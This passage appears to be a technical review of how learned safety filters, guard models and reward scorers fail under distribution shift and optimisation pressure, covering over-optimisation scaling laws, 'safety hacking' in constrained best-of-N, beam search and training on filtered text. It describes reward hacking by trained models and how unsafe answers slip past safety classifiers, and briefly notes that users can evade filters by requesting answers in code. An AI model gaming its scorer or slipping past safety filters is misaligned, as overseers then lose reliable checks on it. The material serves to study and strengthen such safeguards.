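The translated answers resembled text with about 15 per cent of its words scrambled, a level at which the model was overconfident. Such slightly unfamiliar text may be more worrying for a rejection model than gibberish, since it is also more common. A rejection model that judges one token at a time has no second score to lower its confidence.

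### Languages, formats and lengths

The largest measured failures on real text come from languages that a classifier's training data barely covered. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares several guard models by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the model flags. A perfect score is 100. These are results for harmful prompts:

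| Guard model | English | Chinese | Arabic | 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 95.4 | 77.4 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | 91.1 | 80.3 | 71.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 92.6 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 81.9 |

The older guards do as well as the newer ones in English, so an English test would not have revealed the problem in other languages. Qwen3Guard's developers used machine translation to add 15 languages to its training data, and its larger version performs much better outside English.

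Qwen3Guard-Stream is the closest of these to a rejection model. It labels each token of an answer as safe, controversial or unsafe while the base model is generating the answer. Unlike a rejection model, it labels a token after the base model has chosen it. It also processes the text with its own language model, of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so updating the base model doesn't change the hidden states it uses, as it would for MARA's network.

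Qwen3Guard loses little accuracy when it classifies answers token by token. On English answers, the 8B streaming version has an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads the whole answer first. It also performs similarly across languages, scoring 76.6 in English and 76.0 in Arabic on one set of answers, while WildGuard drops from 74.5 to 44.4.

However, the results for prompts depend on whether "controversial" counts as unsafe, as it does in the table. If it counts as safe, the 8B model scores 70.1 in English and 52.0 in the 30 other languages, so the gap grows from about 11 points to 18. This fits the earlier point about fixed thresholds, because a threshold that works equally well in two languages at one setting may not do so at another.

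Differences between datasets in what counts as unsafe can also look like distribution shift. With the inputs and network unchanged, counting "controversial" as unsafe raises the 8B model's score from 75.5 to 85.7 on Aegis and lowers it from 80.3 to 74.0 on OpenAIModeration, both English prompt benchmarks.

A guard's accuracy can also depend on the format of the text. Many recent language models write long, informal reasoning before they answer. WildGuard has an F1 of 84.4 on ordinary answers to BeaverTails prompts, but 71.4 on reasoning and answers that newer models wrote for prompts from the same source. Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, whose developers collected reasoning text for training, drops only from 85.9 to 83.6. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also measures how quickly the streaming version flags unsafe text. In about 86 per cent of 813 answers without reasoning, the first token it flagged was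 in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. In about 67 per cent of 569 cases with reasoning, it detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show a drop in accuracy. None of these results include calibration, so they don't show whether the guards were confident when they were wrong.

Longer texts cause more false alarms, even if every token looks familiar. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes how evaluations of streaming guards usually count a text as unsafe if the guard triggers at any token, so each extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If false alarms are independent, a guard that stops 2 per cent of safe 200-token answers would stop 18 per cent of safe 2,000-token ones. Qwen3Guard-Stream removes isolated errors by requiring two flagged tokens in a row, but neighbouring tokens share almost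 the same prefix, so a guard that is wrong about one is often wrong about the next. A threshold calibrated on short answers will likewise interfere with more than its intended share of long ones. MARA's training capped answers at 512 tokens, so its rejection model was not trained on anything longer.

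## Over-optimisation against learned scorers in general

Searching for high scores can also produce text that is unfamiliar to the scorer, even when the prompts are ordinary. Quality often improves at first, then gets worse as the search continues. Researchers have measured this pattern mainly in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, and it is less clear how far it applies to a model that only accepts or rejects tokens.

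Some of the clearest measurements use questions with known answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers to each question and let a reward model pick one. These are the percentages of correct picks:

| Questions | Best result at any N | Result at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 |
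| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 |

The base model wrote its answers the same way at every N, so the losses come from selection alone. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain a wrong answer that scores higher.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define four, building on an earlier list by Garrabrant:

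- Regressional: choosing by a noisy score also selects lucky errors. If a rejection model accepts only tokens with an estimated value above 0.5, some of them get in because the estimate is too high.
- Extremal: selection reaches unusual cases where the score no longer tracks the goal. Proxy-RLHF's network, for example, produced garbled, repetitive text with a better-than-average Beaver score.
- Causal: score and goal normally go together, but raising the score directly does nothing for the goal. Careful answers often contain warnings, so a rejection model may learn to favour warnings, but a warning doesn't make dangerous instructions safe.
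- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the score. A user who knows that a filter reacts to certain words can ask for the answer in code.

Their simplest model of selection is itself a hard filter, which keeps every case whose score reaches a threshold. Such a filter is enough to cause regressional and extremal failures.

Regressional failure alone need not make anything worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed:

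expected true gain = proxy gain × true variance ÷ (true variance + noise variance)

If the two variances are equal, a text that scores 2 points above average is really 1 point better on average, and one that scores 4 points above is 2 points better. The scores are inflated, but a higher score still means a better text. This inflation therefore doesn't explain a fall in true quality, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extremal failure.

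### The gold reward model experiment

Measuring the fall precisely would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the true reward.

1. The gold model compared pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they set aside for testing.
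2. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning.
4. The gold model scored the results.

The language models were from the GPT-3 family, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

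best-of-N: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the initial benefit and β how quickly it wears off. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N, which are invented values:

| d | KL (nats) | Approximate N | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
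| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, which is 2 here, and its height is α²/4β. (One of the paper's captions mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score.) At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and falls more gently afterwards.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using N up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still fitted when they tested it up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, at least in their setting. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so over-optimisation affected them less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

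Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach similar scores, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Adding a KL penalty stopped the optimisation earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. MARA relies on such a penalty, which on this evidence would help only if it stopped training before or near the peak in gold score.

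Results for individual prompts vary a lot around the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000 the answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and the experiment doesn't measure the gap between its scores and what people want.

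Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

### More data helps slowly

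Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula for the effect of training data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean one. They repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and N up to 8,192. As the number of comparisons M grew from 600 to 300,000, the largest gain in gold score rose roughly in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M fitted about as well as log M (R² of 0.992 and 0.990) and much better than the square root of M (0.803).

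The theory suggests a KL budget that grows with log M, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more optimisation. But it treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so a comparison provides no information about answers outside the dataset. Real reward models do generalise, and the experiment tested on new prompts, so although the formula may be right, this derivation doesn't fully explain why.

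### When a rise and fall is inevitable

Best-of-N is simple enough to analyse exactly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes each answer by its proxy rank u, the same position between 0 and 1 used to derive the KL formula for best-of-N. If r(u) is the true reward at rank u, the expected true reward is the average of r(u) under the density N·uᴺ⁻¹.

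Their main theorem covers any method with a single strength setting that meets two conditions. When the setting increases, the ratio of the new density to the old must rise with u. The rate at which the log density changes with the setting must also rise with u. Best-of-N meets both. If the true reward is bounded, the theorem states, its average can turn at most once as optimisation gets stronger, and the slope of r at the two ends determines the pattern:

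| r at the lowest ranks | r at the highest ranks | Effect of more optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Steady improvement |
| Rising | Falling | Improvement, then decline |
| Falling | Rising | Decline, then improvement |
| Falling | Falling | Steady decline |

The theorem is too strong as stated. For example, if r(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, r rises at both ends, so by the theorem best-of-N should improve steadily. But the average true reward is 0.55 at N = 4, 0.45 at N = 25 and 0.58 at N = 100, so it turns twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with N. If r itself turns at most once, the average true reward under best-of-N also turns at most once. That condition is plausible for many scorers, but it is an extra assumption.

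A weaker claim still holds for any smooth r. If proxy rank and true reward are positively correlated but r is falling at the top rank, the average true reward of best-of-N must first rise with N and eventually decline. It rises at first because the higher-scoring of two answers is better on average than a single answer exactly when the correlation is positive. It eventually declines because the average approaches the true reward at the top rank as N grows, and it does so from above when r is falling there.

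For example, if an answer at quantile u of the learned score has true reward r(u) = u − ½u²⁰, the true reward rises until about the 89th percentile and then drops to 0.5 at the top. The average true reward under best-of-N sampling is N/(N + 1) − ½N/(N + 20), which is 0.48 for a single answer, 0.75 at N = 8 and 0.57 at N = 100.

### Choosing how hard to optimise

Khalaf and colleagues consider two ways to adjust optimisation pressure more finely than by changing N. One of them, soft best-of-N, draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). At λ = 0 the scores have no influence, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

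"Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models" introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws 1 + N answers, where N is Poisson with mean μ, and keeps the one that scores highest. An answer's rank is the fraction of the model's answers that score below it. The highest rank is below x only if the guaranteed answer and all N extra ones rank below x. The first has probability x and the second has probability exp(−μ(1 − x)), so the kept answer ranks below x with probability x · exp(−μ(1 − x)).

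Best-of-Poisson is useful because it nearly matches an ideal distribution. For a given average proxy score, the distribution closest to the base model is found by multiplying each answer's probability by an exponential function of its score, but computing it exactly would require a sum over all possible answers. If ranks serve as scores, best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of this ideal. It doesn't prevent reward hacking, but its parameter μ can take any positive value, so a developer can stop close to the peak in true reward.

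Their algorithm HedgeTune looks for that peak:

1. Collect a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards, the latter from a stronger judge.
2. Convert the proxy scores to ranks.
3. Find the setting at which a small increase no longer changes the average true reward.

For best-of-N, step 3 requires the integral of r(u) × (1 + N log u) × uᴺ⁻¹ over all ranks to be zero. In the example above, this gives N = 7.8, which HedgeTune rounds to 8. For soft best-of-N, the true reward and the proxy rank must be uncorrelated among the selected answers. The slope can also be zero at the worst setting if quality falls before it rises. Comparing the average reward at the chosen setting with that at nearby settings can help detect this.

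In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy score, except among the top-scoring answers, where they made the true reward fall as the proxy score rose. When the exception covered the top 5 per cent of answers, a well-tuned soft best-of-N earned about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

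The second experiment used trained proxies. A 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 12,600 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold scores. The proxies had only 44 million parameters and learned from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either no label noise or a quarter of the labels wrong. Where the gold score rose and then fell, tuning any of the three methods reached the peak and avoided the decline. If a proxy disagreed with the gold scores throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy. The tuning relied on the true reward in both experiments, so the results show what a developer can gain with a trustworthy judge but offer less guidance on what to do without one.

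### Errors with heavy tails

Limiting the KL divergence is another way to stop early, but how well it protects against over-optimisation depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential.

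Suppose the chance that a proxy score's error exceeds t is 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion texts. A policy that produces such texts once in 100,000 answers, and otherwise writes like the base model, raises its average proxy score by at least 10. These texts become 10 million times more common, but almost all of the policy's answers are unchanged, so its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.00015 nats and the higher score brings almost no real benefit. With rarer and larger errors, the score can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

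This doesn't work with light tails. If the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, raising the average error by 10 in the same way requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however large t is. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit as well. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the error is decisive. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm.

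Kwa and colleagues then looked at the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors, though one test of the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1 per cent of answers would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original policy. So heavy tails were probably not a problem for these models, but other reward models could have them.

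The same paper also analyses a score threshold, which is closer to a rejection model than a KL limit is. If every text must score at least t, and errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average quality of passing texts returns to the base model's as t increases. For example, suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution and one text in a million gets an error of +100. At a threshold of 3, about 1,350 texts in a million pass because of their quality and one because of its error. At 6, only one in a billion passes because of its quality, so 99.9 per cent of passing texts pass because of the error.

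Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the failure under a KL penalty. Bounding doesn't help with a threshold, even though a rejection model's output usually lies between 0 and 1. Squeezing scores into that range with a sigmoid leaves their order unchanged, so a matching threshold accepts exactly the same texts. However, the theorem describes what happens as thresholds become extreme, and practical thresholds are moderate.

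### Accepting text and maximising a score

A hard filter has an advantage over best-of-N because it favours the most overrated text no more than any other passing text. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal failure as the result of optimising so hard that outputs are no longer typical, but a mild filter mostly returns typical outputs.

The example r(u) = u − ½u²⁰ gives an idea of the size of this advantage. The table compares a filter on complete texts with best-of-N at about the same KL divergence:

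| Share of texts kept | KL (nats) | True reward with the filter | True reward with best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.72 (N = 4) |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.78 | 0.73 (N = 13) |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.74 | 0.68 (N = 26) |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.53 (N = 271) |

The filter reaches a higher peak than best-of-N, because best-of-N concentrates on the top few per cent, where this scorer is wrong. But a filter that keeps only the top 1 per cent does almost as badly as best-of-N. Raising the threshold helps only while the texts it removes are worse than the average of those it keeps.

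A token-level filter can also be much stricter than it looks, because it tests a text hundreds of times and small chances of rejection add up. This should make it safer in one respect, because a text whose true value drops below the threshold and never recovers passes only if the filter errs at every later token. That would almost never happen if errors were independent, but they tend to persist from one token to the next, as they do in streaming guards. The program also keeps trying tokens after each rejection until one passes. The bad text that gets through will tend to be text that the rejection model consistently overrates, which is also what a search for high scores would find.

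Reinforcement learning removes more of the advantage. MARA's network only accepts or rejects tokens, but its training rewards every increase in the Beaver scores, even after an answer is acceptable, so the network's decisions become a way to maximise a score. Value-filtered decoding is closer to the filter in the table because its estimator isn't rewarded for finding high scores.

Proxy-RLHF's rising Beaver scores fit the first half of the general pattern. The second half remains untested because nobody appears to have published the matching curve from an independent judge for this or any other token-level rejection model.

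### Which results apply to token-level rejection

Khalaf and colleagues' results assume that a method draws complete answers independently and selects among them by a single score. A token-level filter doesn't do this. Tightening it rules out some texts and makes others more likely by varying amounts, and these changes need not follow the order of any final score. The theorem and HedgeTune's formulas therefore don't apply, although a developer can still try several thresholds and use a trusted judge to compare the results. Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve also comes from independent complete answers and, as a fit to data, may not hold elsewhere.

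The heavy-tail result for KL limits carries over more easily. It doesn't require independent samples or independent errors, and it covers any system that appends tokens and receives a score at the end, as MARA does in training. It proves that a policy with a high score and a low KL divergence exists, but a small network that chooses among at most 50 candidates per token may be unable to represent that policy, and training may not find it. The light-tail guarantee and the threshold results require error and quality to be independent, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. The threshold results also apply only to complete texts.

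One part of Aouad and colleagues' theory applies to any method, including a token-level filter. If the true rewards of the base model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a method at a KL divergence of K can raise the average true reward by at most

σ × √(2K)

Reversing the signs in their proof gives the same limit for a loss. For the 200-token filters that refuse 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent of the probability at each step, the limits are about 0.6, 2 and 6.5 standard deviations. The first limit is a meaningful restriction, but the last is so loose that it restricts practically nothing. The limit on losses is less reliable than the limit on gains, because the gold scores for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined had a longer lower tail than a normal distribution.

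## When wrongly accepted text is searched for

A filter's mistakes do more harm when something searches for them. The searcher may be a program that ranks accepted texts, a language model in training, or a person trying to get past the filter. In the simplest case, the filter only accepts or rejects what the base model happens to write, and Bayes' rule gives the share of bad text it lets through.

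### A filter on its own

Suppose that 1 per cent of the base model's answers to a prompt are bad, and that the filter accepts 5 per cent of bad answers and 90 per cent of good ones. The bad share of the accepted answers is

(0.01 × 0.05) ÷ (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.90) = 0.056 per cent

On an unfamiliar topic, 20 per cent of the answers might be bad, and the filter might accept half of those. If it still accepts 90 per cent of good answers, the bad share becomes

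(0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 12.2 per cent

This is more than 200 times higher. Filtering multiplies the odds of a bad answer by the false acceptance rate divided by the correct acceptance rate. The new topic raised the starting odds about 25 times, from 1:99 to 1:4, and made the filter ten times weaker. These two effects multiply.

Drawing again until the filter accepts an answer doesn't change these shares, as long as the draws are independent. An answer accepted on the fiftieth draw comes from the same distribution as one accepted on the first.

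Across different prompts, however, redrawing can raise the share of accepted answers that are bad. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that redrawing gives every prompt an answer, including prompts where the filter rejects nearly everything. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 prompts, the filter accepts 90 per cent of answers to 9,900 of them, and every accepted answer is good. For the other 100, it accepts only 2 per cent, and half of those are bad. One draw per prompt yields about 8,912 accepted answers, of which one is bad (0.01 per cent). Redrawing until every prompt has an answer yields about 50 bad answers in 10,000 (0.5 per cent). A developer who tested this filter on single draws would underestimate its failure rate with redrawing by a factor of about 45.

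### Ranking the accepted answers

Many systems filter answers and then rank what is left. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse the simplest version, constrained best-of-N. It draws N complete answers, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. They call it safety hacking when the returned answer is actually unsafe.

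They separate two causes. Contamination is the unsafe share of the accepted answers, which Bayes' rule gives, and amplification is any further increase from the ranking. In the first example above, contamination is 0.056 per cent. If the reward model scored every bad answer above every good one, the highest-scoring of 1,000 accepted answers would be bad 43 per cent of the time, rising to 94 per cent with 5,000. If it scored every bad answer below every good one, ranking would almost eliminate the bad ones.

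What matters, then, is which group supplies the very highest scores. Let a be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above some level t, and let b be the same chance for an unsafe draw. An unsafe answer wins whenever at least one unsafe answer scores above t and no safe one does, so

P(unsafe answer returned) ≥ (1 − a)ᴺ − (1 − a − b)ᴺ

If no safe answer scores above t and b is 0.01, this is 63 per cent for N = 100 and 99 per cent for N = 500.

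Wachi and colleagues also prove that safety hacking becomes certain in the limit if t can be raised along with N so that the expected number of safe answers above t approaches zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. This requires the unsafe answers to have the heavier upper tail of reward scores.

This can happen even if both models are very accurate on average. One of their examples has only two possible answers. The unsafe one has probability ε, passes the filter and scores slightly higher than the safe one. As ε shrinks, so do the average errors of the safety model and the reward model, but picking the highest-scoring of about 3/ε draws still returns the unsafe answer 95 per cent of the time. If ε is one in a thousand, that is 3,000 draws.

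### Measured amplification

A simulation shows the effect with less extreme scores. Each draw is safe and accepted with probability 0.39, unsafe but accepted with probability 0.01, and otherwise rejected. Safe answers have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model adds normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

Wachi and colleagues found that 2.3 per cent of returned answers were unsafe at N = 1 and 99.96 per cent were unsafe at N = 8,192. The average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. At N = 8,192, about 3,200 safe answers are accepted, and their highest score is about 1.5. Only about 80 unsafe answers are accepted, but their scores vary so much more that the highest is about 2.6.

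The result depends heavily on the extra noise in the scores of unsafe answers. Cutting that noise from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced the unsafe share at N = 8,192 to 69.7 per cent. With a noise level of 0.2 for both groups, the unsafe share reached zero by N = 32. A large search is therefore harmless, and even helpful, when the scorer is no noisier on unsafe answers than on safe ones.

They then tested real models on 714 harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each, Llama Guard 3 filtered them, and a reward model ranked those that passed. A separate classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, decided which answers were really unsafe. They ran the test once with Beaver's helpfulness scorer, which also supplied MARA's helpfulness reward, and once with a newer reward model called Skywork. These are the percentages of returned answers that were unsafe:

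| Reason | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe answer passed the filter | 9.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| An unsafe answer outscored every safe one | 0 | 11.7 | 5.3 |
| Total (differs slightly because of rounding) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 6.8 |

Drawing more answers made it much more likely that at least one safe answer was available. Beaver's ranking more than cancelled this benefit, while Skywork's kept most of it. Both rankings used the same answers, filter and safety labels, so the difference comes from the ranking alone. When ShieldGemma replaced the filter, the unsafe share under Beaver's ranking rose less, from 12.1 to 14.8 per cent.

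Beaver may still be scoring helpfulness correctly, since a full answer to a dangerous question may be more helpful than a refusal in the narrow sense of giving the user what they asked for. MARA's separate cost score should offset some of this, but Proxy-RLHF used the helpfulness score alone.

The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes too, so some of the "unsafe" answers may be harmless. But GPT-5-mini's combined ratings of safety and usefulness also fell as N rose with Beaver, so the decline doesn't depend on a single judge.

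### Limiting the amplification

Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which limits how strongly the ranking can favour any answer.

1. The program draws N answers and discards those that the safety model rejects.
2. It clips the reward scores to a fixed range of width R, so an extreme score counts no more than the top of the range.
3. It gives each answer the weight (clipped score − λ) ÷ β, or zero if that is negative, and chooses λ so that the weights average 1.
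4. It picks one answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

The setting β controls how cautious the method is. No weight can exceed 1 + R/β, so

P(unsafe answer returned) ≤ contamination × (1 + R/β)

for every N. This bound follows from a step in their proof and is tighter than the one they state when contamination is low. In the simulation, contamination is 2.5 per cent, R is 4 and β is 1, so at most 12.5 per cent of returned answers can be unsafe. Their stated bound gives 34 per cent. The measured share stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent at every N. With β = 0.02, the method behaves much more like ordinary ranking, and the share reached 15.2 per cent at N = 8,192.

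Constrained pessimistic sampling can't correct the filter's mistakes, so at any level of caution the program may still pick an unsafe answer that passed. When the ranking is good, caution also makes unsafe answers more likely, because it weakens the scorer's ability to avoid them. With Skywork at N = 256, the method returned unsafe answers 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for plain ranking.

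The same reasoning offers little protection with a token-level filter, because the filter can make some texts more than a billion times more likely. The results for constrained best-of-N also require N complete answers drawn independently. Wachi and colleagues explicitly exclude beam search, tree search and other methods that choose text step by step. They suspect, but don't test, that repeatedly steering a text towards high scores could amplify a filter's errors more than ranking complete answers does.

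### Searching step by step

Beam search keeps several unfinished texts. At each step, the program extends each one in several ways, scores the extensions and keeps the few with the highest scores. The number it keeps is the beam width. A wider beam gives the program more chances to find both good text and text that the scorer overrates. The experiments on this question had mixed results on which effect is larger, and none of them used a token-level rejection model.

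The newest experiment, in *Look Ahead* (2026), tested beam search in robot control. With a width of 4, the search succeeded 18 per cent of the time, while the same robot policy without search never succeeded. Doubling the width to 8 lowered the success rate to 10 per cent and nearly doubled the running time. The search relied on a coverage heuristic, so it is unclear how far the result applies to learned scorers of text.

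One reason for caution about beam search is that once it drops the beginning of the best answer, it can't recover that answer, however accurate its later scores are. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study a version that prunes by the language model's own probabilities and uses a reward model only to choose among the finished answers. They show that if the best token has probability 1/C at each step, the search can lose the best answer at least half the time unless it draws more than C²/16 samples from each prefix. For C = 50, that threshold is about 156 samples.

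This worst case is of limited concern because it requires C to be at least 50 and far below the fourth root of the vocabulary size. The vocabulary would therefore need many more than 6 million tokens, and real ones have around 100,000. It matters more in practice that extra samples make such losses rarer but don't reduce the reward model's own error. A rejection model can also cause irreversible losses, since a false rejection permanently rules out a good continuation.

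Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested the effect of beam width directly. Their search compares whole reasoning steps, each about a paragraph long. They assume that one candidate is correct and better than the others by Δ, and that the scorer adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every candidate. Among n candidates, noise inflates the highest incorrect score by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). This inflation exceeds the correct candidate's advantage once n passes

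1 + exp(Δ² ÷ 2σ²)

The limit is between 2 and 3 candidates if Δ = σ, about 8 if Δ = 2σ, and about 91 if Δ = 3σ. With a slightly better scorer, the search can therefore be much larger.

The assumptions Dalal and colleagues make don't imply their conclusion that a search beyond this limit can do worse than taking a single sample. All candidates' scores have the same amount of noise, so the correct candidate is always more likely to score highest than any particular incorrect one. With Δ = σ and 16 candidates, the top scorer is correct 26 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent for a random pick. The formula only gives the approximate point where the best incorrect score overtakes the correct one on average. Inflated scores alone don't make a search harmful here, as with the normally distributed errors that Gao and colleagues analysed.

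Their experiment used 5,975 questions and two scorers. One was perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds its own text, so that the search favours reasoning the model is confident about. The other was Math-Shepherd, a model trained to judge whether each reasoning step is correct. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the beam width went from 1 (no search) to 4:

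| Language model | Perplexity | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The two drops with perplexity could be due to chance, since the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. If the drops are real, equal noise alone can't explain them. Perhaps some wrong answers are unusually fluent, or scores vary more for wrong answers, as in the simulation by Wachi and colleagues.

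One of their case studies covers 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly without search and wrongly with it. The wrong answers consistently had better perplexity scores. This is less informative than it seems, because a search for high scores will usually find higher ones whether the answers are right or wrong. More usefully, the two leading candidates scored within 0.1 of each other in 44 per cent of 2,770 choices, so the scorer often had little basis for choosing between them.

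Results with the trained scorer were still improving at the widest beam tested. This scorer resembles a rejection model more than perplexity does, so the experiment provides no evidence that searching against a learned step scorer makes results worse at small beam widths.

Beam search may need much wider beams when its guidance is poorly suited to search. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs cases in which a value function leads beam search to discard every good opening. In one, the search fails for any width up to 2^(H/2 − 1), where H is the length of the text in tokens. For a 40-token text, that is more than 500,000 beams. Like the worst case from He and colleagues, these examples show that failure is possible but don't show that it is common.

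*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) provides the best evidence that larger searches can fail when guided by learned scorers. With few candidates, search guided by a trained verifier did better than repeatedly sampling independent solutions. With more candidates, its advantage shrank, and repeated sampling eventually did better. On some problems, the verifier ranked every path to a correct solution low, so the search abandoned them all. The experiments used beam widths up to 16, four times the largest Dalal and colleagues tried, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

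An ordinary token-level filter follows only one text, so it favours overrated text less than these searches do. A developer who ran several filtered texts in parallel and kept the highest-scoring one would lose this advantage.

### Training the base model on accepted text

Once a developer trains the base model on accepted text, repeated filtering no longer has the harmless effect of independent redraws.

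The first example had 1 per cent bad answers and an average false acceptance rate of 5 per cent. Suppose the filter accepts all answers of one rare bad kind, which make up 1 in 10,000 answers, and about 4 per cent of other bad answers. It still accepts 90 per cent of good answers. In each round, the developer trains the model until it reproduces the distribution of accepted answers exactly, then filters the model's new answers.

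| Rounds of filtering and training | Bad share of answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.056% |
| 3 | 0.014% |
| 50 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 79% |

At first, training removes most of the bad answers and seems to work. But the filter accepts the blind-spot answers slightly more often than good ones, so their odds grow by 11 per cent (a factor of 1/0.9) in every round. Real training is less exact, and few developers would repeat it 100 times. However, reinforcement learning that rewards acceptance also favours the blind-spot answers at every update.

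Experiments with other kinds of checkers show a similar rise and fall in quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier to training with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave rose sharply during training, but a panel of reference judges found much smaller gains that soon levelled off. On HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger verifier reached 0.316 at the last checkpoint and was still improving.

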